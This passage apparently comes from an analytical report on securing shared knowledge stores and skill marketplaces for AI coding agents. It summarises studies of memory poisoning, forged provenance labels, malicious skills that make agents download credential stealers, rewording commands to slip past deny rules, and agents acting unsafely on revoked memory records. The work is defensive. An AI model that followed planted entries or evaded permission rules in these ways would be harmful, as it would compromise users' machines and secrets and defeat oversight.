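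This kind of detection works best if attackers don't know the rules, which are difficult to hide in an open-source project like cq. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) compares reputation systems that rely on secrecy to cryptography before it had a formal theory of security. The paper proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee that holds under very pessimistic assumptions.

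A contributor who behaves well for months and then turns hostile is especially hard to catch. Bhardwaj (2026) tested this in *SuperLocalMemory*, using a memory system that several agents share on one computer. A simulated contributor made 100 normal operations and then 100 that inserted contradictory content. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 the system requires for writing or deleting.

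The test doesn't show how many bad notes got through before the block. The paper also describes a different rule for updating trust, in which scores start at 1 and change by small steps that shrink as an agent's history grows. If the 100 normal operations leave the score at 1, an agent could write about 84 contradictory notes under that rule before its score fell below 0.3.

The system also has to detect bad notes. It can detect a note that contradicts an earlier one, but this check misses false claims about subjects that no earlier note covers. The system should therefore check new claims from trusted contributors as carefully as anyone else's, especially if a mistake could do serious damage.

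### Agreement between groups that usually disagree

The social network X has a programme called Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings both find it helpful. In simplified form, its algorithm explains each rating as

rating = baseline + i + f × g

Here g is +1 or −1, depending on which side the rater usually takes. f measures how much more the note appeals to one side than the other, and i measures its appeal to both. X uses i to decide whether to show the note.

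A store could use the same method. Suppose 90 customers of a payment company, Northpay, and 10 customers of its rival, Southpay, rate two entries, and the baseline is 0.5:

| Entry | Northpay customers | Southpay customers | Average | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always use Northpay" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Read the body of every reply" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.3 |

The advertisement has the higher average rating, but the useful advice has the higher i. Another thousand fake Northpay customers would raise the advertisement's average and leave its i at zero. To raise i, an attacker would need accounts that had for some time rated entries the way Southpay customers do.

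The method requires many people to rate the same entries, because the algorithm learns from past ratings who usually disagrees. A note on a rare problem may never get enough ratings. Some subjects also have no opposing groups, and a correct entry that helps only Southpay's customers could still fail. The method therefore suits recommendations of products and tools better than narrow technical facts.

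### Keeping a separate reputation for each kind of task

A contributor may know a lot about one subject and little about another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied whether a platform should score each agent separately for each skill. They use "skill" to mean an ability, such as handling payments, not a folder of instructions.

Xia and Wang used published results from 14 agents on 168 tasks involving apps such as those for payments, phone calls and notes. The best single agent succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each type of app would have raised this to 54.2%. They picked the agents after seeing the results, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller. On a harder set of tasks, separate scores for each type of app added almost nothing. The agents ran on models from 2024.

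Separate scores leave little evidence for each ability, so the platform borrows some from related ones. In Xia and Wang's rule, a result on a related ability counts one tenth as much as a direct result:

estimate = (n × s + 0.1 × r × q) / (n + 0.1 × r)

The agent has completed n tasks of the required kind with an average score of s, and r related tasks with an average score of q.

Attackers can exploit this. Suppose an agent can't do phone tasks and has never been given one, but has done one note-taking task perfectly. Then n is 0, and the estimate is 0.1 / 0.1, or 1, the maximum. The platform therefore sends it the phone tasks. In the test, the gap in ability between the best available agent and the chosen one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

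Limiting the number of note-taking tasks that count doesn't help, because attackers need only one. Reducing the one-tenth weight doesn't help either, because the weight cancels out. Xia and Wang also tried borrowing only between abilities that were correlated in the data, but note-taking and phone tasks were correlated among honest agents. A detector identified the attackers perfectly but made no difference until the platform acted on its warnings.

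The attack gained nothing when the platform borrowed no evidence from other kinds of task for an agent that had never attempted the required kind. An attacker can get past this rule by attempting one phone task and failing. In the test, 64 perfect note-taking tasks then raised the estimate to 6.4 / 7.4, or 0.86, which was enough to win the phone tasks again. With two or more failures, the attack didn't succeed within 64 tasks.

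Xia and Wang consider this a heavy burden, but an automated agent could complete 64 easy tasks with little effort. They say they do not claim Sybil resistance. Their results also apply only where a program can check whether a task succeeded. If the scores depended on users' opinions, an attacker could fake those too.

The same problem could arise with contributors to a store. Someone could build a good reputation with simple tips on formatting Python code and then publish dangerous advice about payments. A store should therefore not count a contributor's reputation in other subjects until they have a record in the new one, and it should require more than one report if the advice could cause serious harm.

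### When honest agents confirm the same mistake

Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular error in a unit. If five agents judge the unit independently, the chance that all five overlook the error is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five run on the same model and share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 30%. The five organisations behind them may be real, honest and unconnected, so counting organisations wouldn't reveal the problem.

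Statisticians have a standard formula for how much evidence such reports contain. If every pair of reports has a correlation of ρ, then n reports are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to 20 perfect reports and puts the result into Cairn's rule.

| Correlation between reports | Equivalent independent reports | Cairn's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.895 |
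| 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.696 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.542 |

If reports from the same model had a correlation of 0.5, even a million of them would provide only about as much information as two independent reports. A few reports from other sources would then give a store more information than thousands of extra reports from that model.

Different models often share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with a similar design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. The 60% figure comes from test questions, so it may not hold for reports on shared solutions.

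The breakdown by model family in *Architecture* addresses part of this problem, because it would let an agent see whether 800 confirmations all came from one family. But the agent should not treat confirmations from three families as three fully independent opinions, because different models often make the same errors. The breakdown also depends on agents accurately reporting which model they run on, unless someone else verifies their reports.

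The store can make the problem worse by steering most agents to the same top entry. Wilson lists this loss of variety as a risk and says that cq needs a way to reward new approaches, but doesn't specify one. Mistakes can also spread before they reach the store. For example, five contributors' agents might read the same incorrect blog post and submit five units that seem to support each other. Recording each unit's sources would help reviewers notice this.

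The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Stripe's reply to a real request is evidence of this kind, but a stand-in server that the agent wrote may repeat the agent's mistakes about how Stripe works. A store should therefore give more weight to tests against the real service, and for important entries it should ask for at least one test not written by the contributor's agent.

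## Deciding what an agent may do with a solution it retrieves

Users can't make a store demand better tests, but they can limit what their own agents do with its entries. For each agent, the user or the user's employer has to decide, in this order:

1. which stores it may search
2. what evidence an entry needs
3. whether the model reads the entry as information or follows it as instructions
4. which permissions the agent has while it uses the entry
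5. when it must ask a person

### Which stores to search and what evidence to demand

An agent should search the most trusted store first, which usually means its own notes, then the company's store, and a public commons only if neither has an answer. This order also protects secrets, because searching a public store for an error message from an unreleased product reveals to the store's operator that the product exists. Companies can enforce their choice of stores; in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, administrators can restrict which plugin marketplaces employees may add. Agents restricted in this way miss some answers to rare problems, which a large public store is most likely to have.

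Riskier actions call for more evidence. One reasonable scale, in which each row adds to the one above, is:

| What the agent would do | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Edit code that a person will review | The entry fits the software version, and nobody has revoked it |
| Change how a program handles payments or passwords | A test that failed before the fix and passed after it |
| Install a package or run a script | A known contributor, a pinned hash and a sandbox run |
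| Delete data, send messages or move money | A person's approval of that particular action |

### Ranking entries by where they came from

The agent's own retrieval software can also prefer entries from trusted sources. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested this in CURATOR, a system that decides which notes a small agent keeps in memory and which it accepts from other agents. Each note gets a score:

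score = (value − λ × harm) / size

Value estimates how much the note will help with future tasks, and λ sets the weight given to harm. Harm includes a provenance term that depends on whether the note came from outside, how much it has reinforced itself over past sessions, and how closely it resembles an instruction to the agent.

The team planted notes that looked helpful on questions the attacker had chosen. Without the provenance term, the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, because a note written to look useful earns a high value. With the term, it never succeeded, whether the team planted two notes or fifteen.

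The attack success rate was zero because every planted note had to pass an admission check as an outside note, and the check scored all of them below its threshold, so the agent never used them. When attackers could forge the label so that their notes appeared to be the agent's own, the success rate rose to 0.30 with fifteen notes. Someone who takes over a colleague's account would have a similar advantage. An agent can also remove the label by accident if it summarises a hostile web page and saves the summary as its own note.

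The planted notes were also easier for CURATOR to detect because they read like instructions. Honest notes from other agents came from outside too, but they passed because they didn't read that way. A plain false statement doesn't read like an instruction either, so this sign would not help detect it.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested plain false statements on Aegis, a memory system made by the author's own company. Karunanidhi planted three false statements for each of 120 questions, and these 360 statements made up about 1.2% of the memory. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens everything before storing it, but it refused none of the 360.

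Aegis ranks notes mainly by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and trust in their source. Notes from the user's own conversations have a trust of 0.7, and untrusted notes have 0. The table compares a closely matching outside note with a less relevant note of the user's own, leaving out the smaller parts of the score.

| Weights | Outside note (similarity 0.9) | User's own note (similarity 0.5) |
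|---|---|---|
| Original: similarity 0.60, trust 0.15 | 0.540 | 0.405 |
| Changed: similarity 0.45, trust 0.35 | 0.405 | 0.470 |

With the original weights, an outside note wins if its similarity is more than 0.175 higher (0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60). The false statements used the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of about 0.32, so the trust weight had no measurable effect. The changed weights raised the required advantage to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

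But the changed weights also ranked correct outside notes too low. In another test, Karunanidhi planted no false notes and marked the notes with the true answers as untrusted. Adding the trust weight cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. Users of a public commons are in much the same position, because they search it for answers that only strangers have.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved notes may come from untrusted sources, but has not built this. The limit would have to be low. In the first test, the false statements took up three of the 15 notes retrieved for each question, so a limit of three would have let them all through.

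An agent shouldn't trust an entry more because of how it is worded. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes scoring an entry's source and content separately and using the lower score, so that confident wording can't raise the trust given to an unknown source.

### Information or instructions

An agent's software can present a retrieved entry as a claim to check or as a procedure to follow. It should always present knowledge units and answers as claims. It can show their source and age, and include an instruction to test them before relying on them.

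Skills are harder to treat this way, because their purpose is to give instructions. In its guide to skills, Anthropic distinguishes reference content, such as a team's naming rules, from task content, such as the steps for releasing a program. A skill's author can add a setting that prevents the model from starting the skill unless the user asks. This setting makes sense for any skill that publishes, pays or deletes.

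Just loading a skill can be risky, because it may contain commands that Claude Code runs during loading. When a skill from the user's online account loads in a terminal session on the user's own machine, Claude Code leaves these commands as text without running them. Users would be wise to treat any skill from a stranger the same way.

Labeling an entry "information" reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still reads the entry in the same text as the user's request. Firm limits have to come from outside the model. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, the Claude Code program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions only influence what the model tries to do.

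### What skills can do and what they declare

To set sensible permissions, a user has to know what a skill needs. In their October 2026 study of 6,309 marketplace skills, Pandey and colleagues had a model read every file in each skill and list the kinds of action it could have an agent take. Half the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could read passwords or keys. Shell access matters most because an agent can use it to do most of the other things.

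A skill's author can list the tools it uses in the header of SKILL.md, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header included this list. Of those 770 lists, 22% were accurate, 59% left out something the skill could do, and 39% included something it didn't need, with some making both errors. On ClawHub, 88% of the lists left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp. An author also can't use the list to declare that a skill reads passwords.

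This list names the tools that the agent may use without asking. It does not forbid any others, though users could easily misread it as a limit. If an author leaves out a tool, the user still sees a prompt for it. Listing an unnecessary tool is more dangerous, because it removes a prompt that might have stopped an attack.

Pandey and colleagues therefore suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor use a skill's files to write a capability profile, tied to one exact version of the skill. For a skill that uploads reports, the profile might say that it runs a script, reads a local file, uses an access key and contacts an outside service. The user would then check where the report goes and what else the key gives access to. Reviewers could start with the skills that have the riskiest combinations of capabilities. Only 397 of the 6,309 skills could both read passwords or keys and send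 data out, which is few enough for people to review by hand.

These figures are a model's estimates of what skills could do. In sandbox runs, 91 of the 770 skills used a capability the list covers, and 54 of those 91 used one that the skill's author had not declared. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the paper's authors work, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

### Tying approval to verification

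If an agent asks permission for everything, people stop reading the requests. Metere proposes that agents ask only about irreversible actions, and that a skill's verification level decide when they ask. An irreversible action is one the software can't undo by itself, such as sending an email or deleting a file on someone else's server. Reversible actions go ahead without permission at every level, and the software keeps what it needs to undo them.

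| Level | What someone has established | Irreversible action the skill declares | Irreversible action it doesn't declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing, even if the skill has a valid signature | Ask | Ask |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer vouches that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | Allow and log | Ask |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials in which the log matched the actual changes | Allow and log, but stop if the two stop matching | Ask |
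| Formal | Software has checked a proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | Same as tested | Ask |

Metere describes the last level as an aspiration. Most skills from public stores would start as unverified, so their users would see the most prompts.

The declarations are more precise than the list in a skill's header because they name a target, such as one web host, one folder or a payment of a certain amount. The person or company running the agent sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Metere prefers fixed levels to a sliding trust score because an agent might argue its way to a higher score.

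The rule depends on accurate declarations. If a declaration omits a capability the solution needs, the user gets an extra prompt, but if it includes an unnecessary one, the agent gains a power that nobody will question. The reviewer therefore has to look for both errors.

Metere's paper also gives two rules for undeclared actions. In one passage the software refuses them, and in another it consults a decision-maker, which can be a person, a written policy or a remote service. Refusing is safer when nobody is available to answer.

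A rule that restricts only irreversible actions won't stop an agent from reading a password, because reading changes nothing. The theft happens when the agent sends the password somewhere, so the software should treat any network request to an undeclared address as irreversible, even if it looks like an ordinary download.

### One installer in three settings

Suppose an agent reads in an unverified knowledge unit that a program crashes because a graphics component is missing, and that the fix is to download an installer and run `python3 setup.py`. Metere's rule requires approval here because an installer can make changes that the software can't undo.

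The prompt would show little more than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the same command to show how a prompt can look routine but authorise whatever the script contains. The person approving it needs to see the script or have a policy that makes their decision less important.

| Setting | Policy | What it blocks | Useful work it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby machine | The agent may run the installer in a container that has a copy of the project and no passwords. It must ask before running it anywhere else. | Theft of saved passwords, and changes to the rest of the computer | Time to set up the container, and fixes that need a driver on the main system |
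| Company laptop | The agent may read the unit but may install software only from the company's approved list. | The installer, even if the employee would have approved it | A correct fix has to wait for a review |
| Build server | The agent may run only commands on a fixed list and can't search public stores. Everything else fails without a prompt. | The installer, and any advice that changed since the last build | The build may stay broken until morning |

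*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. On the hobby machine, if the user gives the container access to their home folder, the installer can read everything in that folder. The installer can also change the copy of the project, so the user should look at the changes before running the project outside the container.

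On the company laptop, Claude Code applies deny rules before allow rules, so an employee can't override a broad ban with a narrow permission. But it compares each rule with the text of the command, so an agent could still start a banned installer by wording the command differently. Anthropic therefore recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. The company also needs to review approval requests quickly, or employees will run the installer by hand.

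**On the build server**, nobody can answer a prompt, and the machine may hold the keys for publishing the company's software, which a malicious installer could use to send harmful code to every customer. Claude Code has a mode for this situation that refuses any action it would otherwise ask about. The agent can still record why the build failed and propose adding the installer and its hash to the build settings. If a person approves the change, the server can run that version from then on.

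### Signs that the controls are failing

**People approve without reading.** Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of those requests may be harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

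An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for using that classifier by default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers may be more careful in real work. A company could check how careful its own staff are by occasionally showing them a harmless prompt that looks dangerous.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions too quickly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still did so. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among the others. This suggests that warnings alone won't solve the problem,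 though it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

Asking users fewer, better questions might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of single actions, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

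Permissions accumulate because when a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the rule for all future sessions in that project. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` would also allow the installer above. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule of their own to allow some shell commands, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

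Someone has to remove old permissions deliberately. In *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, Trent (2026) recommends keeping a list of approved skills that records each one's owner, source, hash, permissions and last review. Trent also recommends checking for unused skills every quarter and immediately revoking any skill that no longer has an owner. Permissions could also expire by default, so that someone has to decide to keep each one.

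**People take missing warnings as proof of safety.** An entry may have no warning because it passed a scan, or because the scan failed or never started. Aegis gave no warning about any of the 360 false statements. An agent's software should show "not checked" and "checked, nothing found" as different results.

A session without prompts is just as ambiguous, since an old rule may have approved everything. The user can check a log to find out, but only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. If the graphics installer turned out to be malicious a month later, the other developers might not be able to tell which of their machines had run it.

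## Revoking a bad solution and repairing what it has affected

The operators of a store can delete the entry for a malicious installer in seconds, but the machines that ran the installer stay infected, and other agents may still hold copies of the advice. So the operators also have to find out who used the entry and help them repair the damage.

Suppose a knowledge unit in a public commons advises agents to retry a failed Stripe payment after one second. Some payments that seem to have failed actually went through, so shops that follow the advice charge some customers twice.

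### From the first report to the repair

The store's operators could deal with the unit in eight steps:

1. Receive a report that names the unit and its version and includes evidence, such as a log with two charges for one order.
2. Decide whether the report is right, and whether to hide the unit while someone checks.
3. Mark the unit as revoked, with the date, the reason and a link to a replacement.
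4. Stop serving it in search results, in direct lookups and through every mirror and cache.
5. Tell everyone who retrieved it.
6. Trace derived copies, meaning anything that people or agents made from the unit, such as merged entries, agents' memories and code.
7. Repair those copies and their effects. Here the shops have to correct their programs and refund customers. After a malicious skill, users would also have to replace every password and key it could have read.
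8. Hear appeals, and restore the unit if the report was wrong.

Operators may want to keep the text of a revoked unit because investigators and past users need to see what it contained. This is called soft revocation, and it is safe only if ordinary searches exclude the unit.

To notify past users, the store needs a record of who retrieved what, but that record also reveals what each company is working on. A more private method is to publish the identifiers of revoked entries and let each company's software check them against its own log.

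Reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. ClawHub's users can report malicious listings, misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions. OpenClaw asks them to report security flaws in a skill's code to the skill's publisher instead, and it doesn't list wrong advice as a reason to report a skill. Even after a published warning, a malicious skill can stay available for months. JFrog described one called omnicogg in March 2026, and Unit 42 found it still available for download in mid-May.

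### Choosing what to revoke

Operators can revoke one version of an entry, the whole entry, its contributor or a signing key. Revoking too little leaves the danger in place, but revoking too much deprives users of sound solutions.

| What to revoke | When it makes sense | What should stay available |
|---|---|---|
| One version | A bad update to a sound entry | Earlier and later versions |
| The whole entry | No version is sound | The contributor's other entries |
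| A contributor | Strong evidence of deliberate harm | Other people's entries |
| A signing key | Someone has stolen the key, or may have | Entries signed before the theft |

ClawHub has separate commands for some of these cases, according to Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a page of instructions for the registry's moderators. Revoking a version removes it permanently and makes the newest safe version the current one. If no usable version remains, the skill stays hidden. Banning a user cancels their access tokens and hides all their skills.

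When an account is stolen, the operators should lock it rather than ban it, and revoke only the versions published since the break-in. A ban would also hide the owner's years of sound work.

When a developer's key is stolen, the store needs a cut-off date for trusting its signatures. If a thief copied the key on 10 June and the developer noticed on 20 June, the store can reject everything signed with it after 10 June and keep the older entries, as long as a public log shows when each signature was made. Without such a log, the thief could backdate new signatures, and the store would have to stop trusting every entry signed with the key until the developer signed the sound ones again.

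### What package registries and certificates offer

Registries of ordinary software have long had to weigh the safety of removing a package against the risk of breaking programs that depend on it. In March 2016, a programmer removed an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and builds failed in thousands of projects that depended on it. npm then restricted authors' right to remove packages that others use.

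PyPI, the Python package registry, lets authors "yank" a faulty release. Installation software then skips that release unless a user has asked for exactly that version. This keeps existing projects working, but it would be the wrong response to malware, because users who had pinned the malicious version would still receive it. Registries therefore delete malicious files, and npm often also puts an empty placeholder under the old name so that nobody else can claim the name.

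Web browsers have a similar problem with certificates, which confirm that a website belongs to its apparent owner. The authorities that issue certificates publish signed lists of the ones they have revoked. But for a long time, most browsers accepted a certificate if they couldn't check whether it had been revoked, so an attacker could hide a revocation by blocking the check. Some authorities now issue certificates that expire within days, which limits the damage even if the browser never learns of a revocation.

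An agent's software has to make the same choice when it can't reach the store's list of revoked entries. It could reasonably keep reading harmless notes for a day, but it should refuse to install or run anything until it has a current list.

### How The Update Framework detects an old list

An attacker who controls a mirror can't forge the store's signature. But the attacker can keep handing out last week's list, which has a genuine signature and still includes the bad entry. The Update Framework (TUF), a free design for secure software updates, protects against this with four kinds of signed file:

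| File | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign the other files | Several people together, with keys they keep offline |
| Targets | The name and hash of every approved file | The people who approve entries |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | The store's software |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot | The store's software, often every day |

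To revoke a skill, the operators publish a new targets file without it. The user's software installs only what the current file lists, so it doesn't need a separate list of banned skills.

Each of these files has a version number and an expiry date. Suppose the store signs a new timestamp each day that is valid for three days, and an agent's software last accepted number 41, from 11 June. On 12 June the operators revoke the payment unit and sign number 42.

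| What the mirror sends | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Number 42 on 12 June | Accepts it and drops the unit |
| Number 40 on 12 June | Rejects it, because it has already seen number 41 |
| Number 41 again on 12 June | Accepts it and goes on using the unit |
| Number 41 again on 15 June | Rejects it, because it expired on 14 June |

The attacker can therefore delay the revocation by two or three days at most. A newly installed agent is slightly more exposed because, with no earlier number to compare, it would accept number 40 until that expires on 13 June.

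A shorter expiry period narrows the gap but makes the store more fragile. If each timestamp lasted a day and the signing service was down for two days, every agent would reject the whole store.

Splitting the keys also limits the harm from a theft. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be on a computer that is always online. Someone who steals only that key can hide new revocations until the root's holders replace the key, but can't approve a malicious skill.

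cq may need this kind of protection, because Wilson suggests that several organisations could each host a copy of the public commons. Agent skills have nothing comparable yet. Users copy skills to their own machines, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of the skill format, points out that the specification defines no channel for telling those machines about a revocation. Even with TUF, a skill that is already installed stays there unless the agent's software checks it again.

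### How many agents read a bad entry before it is gone

Suppose agents read the payment unit 200 times a day. It takes five days for someone to detect the double charges, one day for the operators to decide, and one more for caches, which hold temporary copies, to refresh:

200 × (5 + 1 + 1) = 1,400 reads

| Improvement | Total reads | Reads avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 0 |
| Caches refresh every hour | about 1,210 | about 190 |
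| Someone detects the problem in two days | 800 | 600 |
| Both | about 610 | about 790 |

The sum assumes that every cache holds the unit for a full day after the decision. If caches refresh at different times, a copy lasts half a day on average, and hourly refreshing saves only about 96 reads. Faster detection is then worth even more by comparison.

A campaign on skills.sh in July 2026 took much longer to detect. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the skills of a real tool called Paperclip, and the copies, harmless at first, began collecting installations on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added installation instructions that made agents download and run a program that steals passwords and keys. Zenity Labs noticed the attack late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of its report.

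The harmful version was therefore available for about three weeks, and an instant response to the report would have shortened that by only about 2%. By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations for the whole family of skills. The count includes repeat installations and some from before 11 July, so nobody knows how many people were affected.

The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. At 200 reads a day, there would be about 17 reads in two hours, compared with about 4,400 in 22 days. PyPI has many researchers who examine new packages as they appear, and skill registries would probably gain more from attracting such researchers than from removing bad skills faster.

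Removal also didn't uninstall the skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete them by hand.

### When a memory still returns revoked facts

A memory system can also return a revoked fact to an agent even after marking it as invalid. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested this on five widely used agent memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

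They wrote nine scenarios. In eight, an old rule allowed something harmful, such as staff sending customers' personal data to outside vendors, and a newer rule forbade it. In the ninth, the revoked record was an order to grant someone access. They stored both records, queried the memory with an ordinary question and passed the results to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

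The team stored the records in two ways. It either entered the revocation in the system's own format or supplied ordinary text from which the system had to work out that the new rule replaced the old one.

| System | Revocation entered directly | Revocation stated only in text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked record with its mark | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld the record by default, but returned it with the filter switched off | Recorded none and kept both rules |
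| langmem and cognee | Deleted the old record | Recorded none and kept both rules |
| Zep | Offers no way to do this | Recorded 6 of 9, but hid the mark from applications |

Revocation failed in three ways:

- The system never recorded it, so it treated both rules as current. This happened with cognee, langmem and mem0 when they had only text to go on.
- The system recorded it but didn't show the mark to the application, which therefore couldn't filter out the old rule. This was Zep's problem.
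- The system recorded it and showed the mark, but its search returned the old rule anyway. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it once the team had switched off its filter.

Graphiti and mem0 without its filter returned the revoked record together with its replacement, so Shen and colleagues measured how agents acted when using them. Both ranked the revoked record first in every scenario, perhaps because the old rules used more absolute wording. Agents chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

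| Defence | Trials with the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records at retrieval | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the agents received only the text of the two rules, without dates or marks, and had no reliable way to tell which was outdated. The experiment doesn't show what agents would do if the outdated rule had a visible "revoked" label. The check of the chosen action had an unrealistic advantage because the team supplied the information about which facts were revoked.

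More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the nine models tested, the rate of unsafe choices ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is in the same price class. GPT-5.5 made unsafe choices 33% of the time. None of the nine is among today's strongest models.

The scenarios mattered more. In the four scenarios where the agent's prompt had no safety rule, agents chose the unsafe action 81% of the time. In the five where the prompt forbade the action, they chose it 12.9% of the time (116 choices), and 83 of those choices came from one scenario about deleting backups. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

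A second agent that consulted the same memory rarely caught the first agent's mistake. In a further test on Graphiti, one agent acted and another independently looked up which action the policy required. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second chose it too in 341 of 354 runs. Restricting dangerous commands didn't help either. Agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs with or without the restriction, and in eight when the memory was filtered.

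### A guard for memories that don't filter

For memories without a usable filter, Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks search results before the agent reads them. It removes records with a visible revocation mark, then withholds the older of any two records that contradict each other. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version guessed which record was older from the order of the results. On a memory that provided no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0% to 100%.

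The finished guard worked as well as the filter when it could see the marks. When systems had to infer revocations from text, the results were mixed:

- On mem0, agents made no unsafe choices.
- On Zep, they still made 315 in 810 trials, compared with 364 without the guard. It caught only four of 14 revoked records.
- On cognee and Graphiti, agents did slightly worse with the guard than without it.
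- Across all the systems, the guard withheld 22 of 132 records that were still current.

All five systems held private memories, in which an organisation had replaced one of its own rules with another. Nobody has run the same test on a public store such as cq's commons or Stack Overflow for Agents, so the 43.1% can't be used to predict results there. The guard withholds the older of two conflicting records, so in a public store an attacker could suppress a sound entry by submitting a newer one that contradicts it.

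The filter's result is more likely to carry over, since an agent can't act on an entry it never receives. A store should therefore exclude revoked entries from searches by default and return them only to someone who asks for the history.

### Tracing merged entries and agents' notes

cq's design lets reviewers combine several contributions into one general unit. In Wilson's example, three companies each report that payment providers send the same notification more than once, and a reviewer turns the reports into one piece of advice. If one of the three turned out to be wrong, the operators should rebuild the unit from the other two. Deleting it would discard sound advice, and leaving it alone might preserve the mistake. cq's design records which contributions went into a merged unit, so its operators could do this.

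Wilson also plans to notify companies that contributed to a public unit if the commons later flags or replaces it. Each company can then decide whether its own version is still correct. Its copy stays active in the meantime, because a problem that Stripe has fixed might persist in the company's own systems. The plan doesn't include notifying people who only read the unit, though they would be most of those affected.

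*Architecture* describes tombstones, records kept after a deletion to preserve the entry's history. cq uses them when it retires unused units, but they would be useful for revoked units too. If another agent later proposed the same one-second retry rule, the store could compare it with the tombstone and warn the reviewer that an earlier version had caused double charges.

Agents' own notes are harder to trace. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, agents that had chosen the unsafe action saved a record of their decision in Graphiti. When the team wrote these records directly into the memory, Graphiti stored all 356 as current facts. New agents with related tasks then chose the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, even though the filter had removed the revoked rule itself. When the records went through Graphiti's normal process, it stored only 43 of 358, and new agents chose the unsafe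 action in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

An agent's note should therefore include the identifiers of the entries it relied on. When a store revokes one of those entries, the software can mark the note as doubtful and have the agent make the decision again.

### Cleaning machines and correcting code

In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent could rebuild a revoked skill from leftovers such as old transcripts, saved files and memory entries. Without a defence, all 88 attempts in their benchmark succeeded. The team designed the cases to make rebuilding possible, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

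The defence erases traces of the skill from several places at once, including the registry, memory, files and transcripts. It then watches for anything trying to save or run something made from what is left. With the defence in place, 10 of the 88 attacks succeeded, as did six of 30 in a separate set.

The second result probably overstates the protection. The defence blocked nothing in that set. It logged 24 cases but let the actions continue, and the benchmark counts the same number of attacks as unsuccessful. The benchmark apparently treats logged attacks as stopped, so the result would measure detection rather than prevention.

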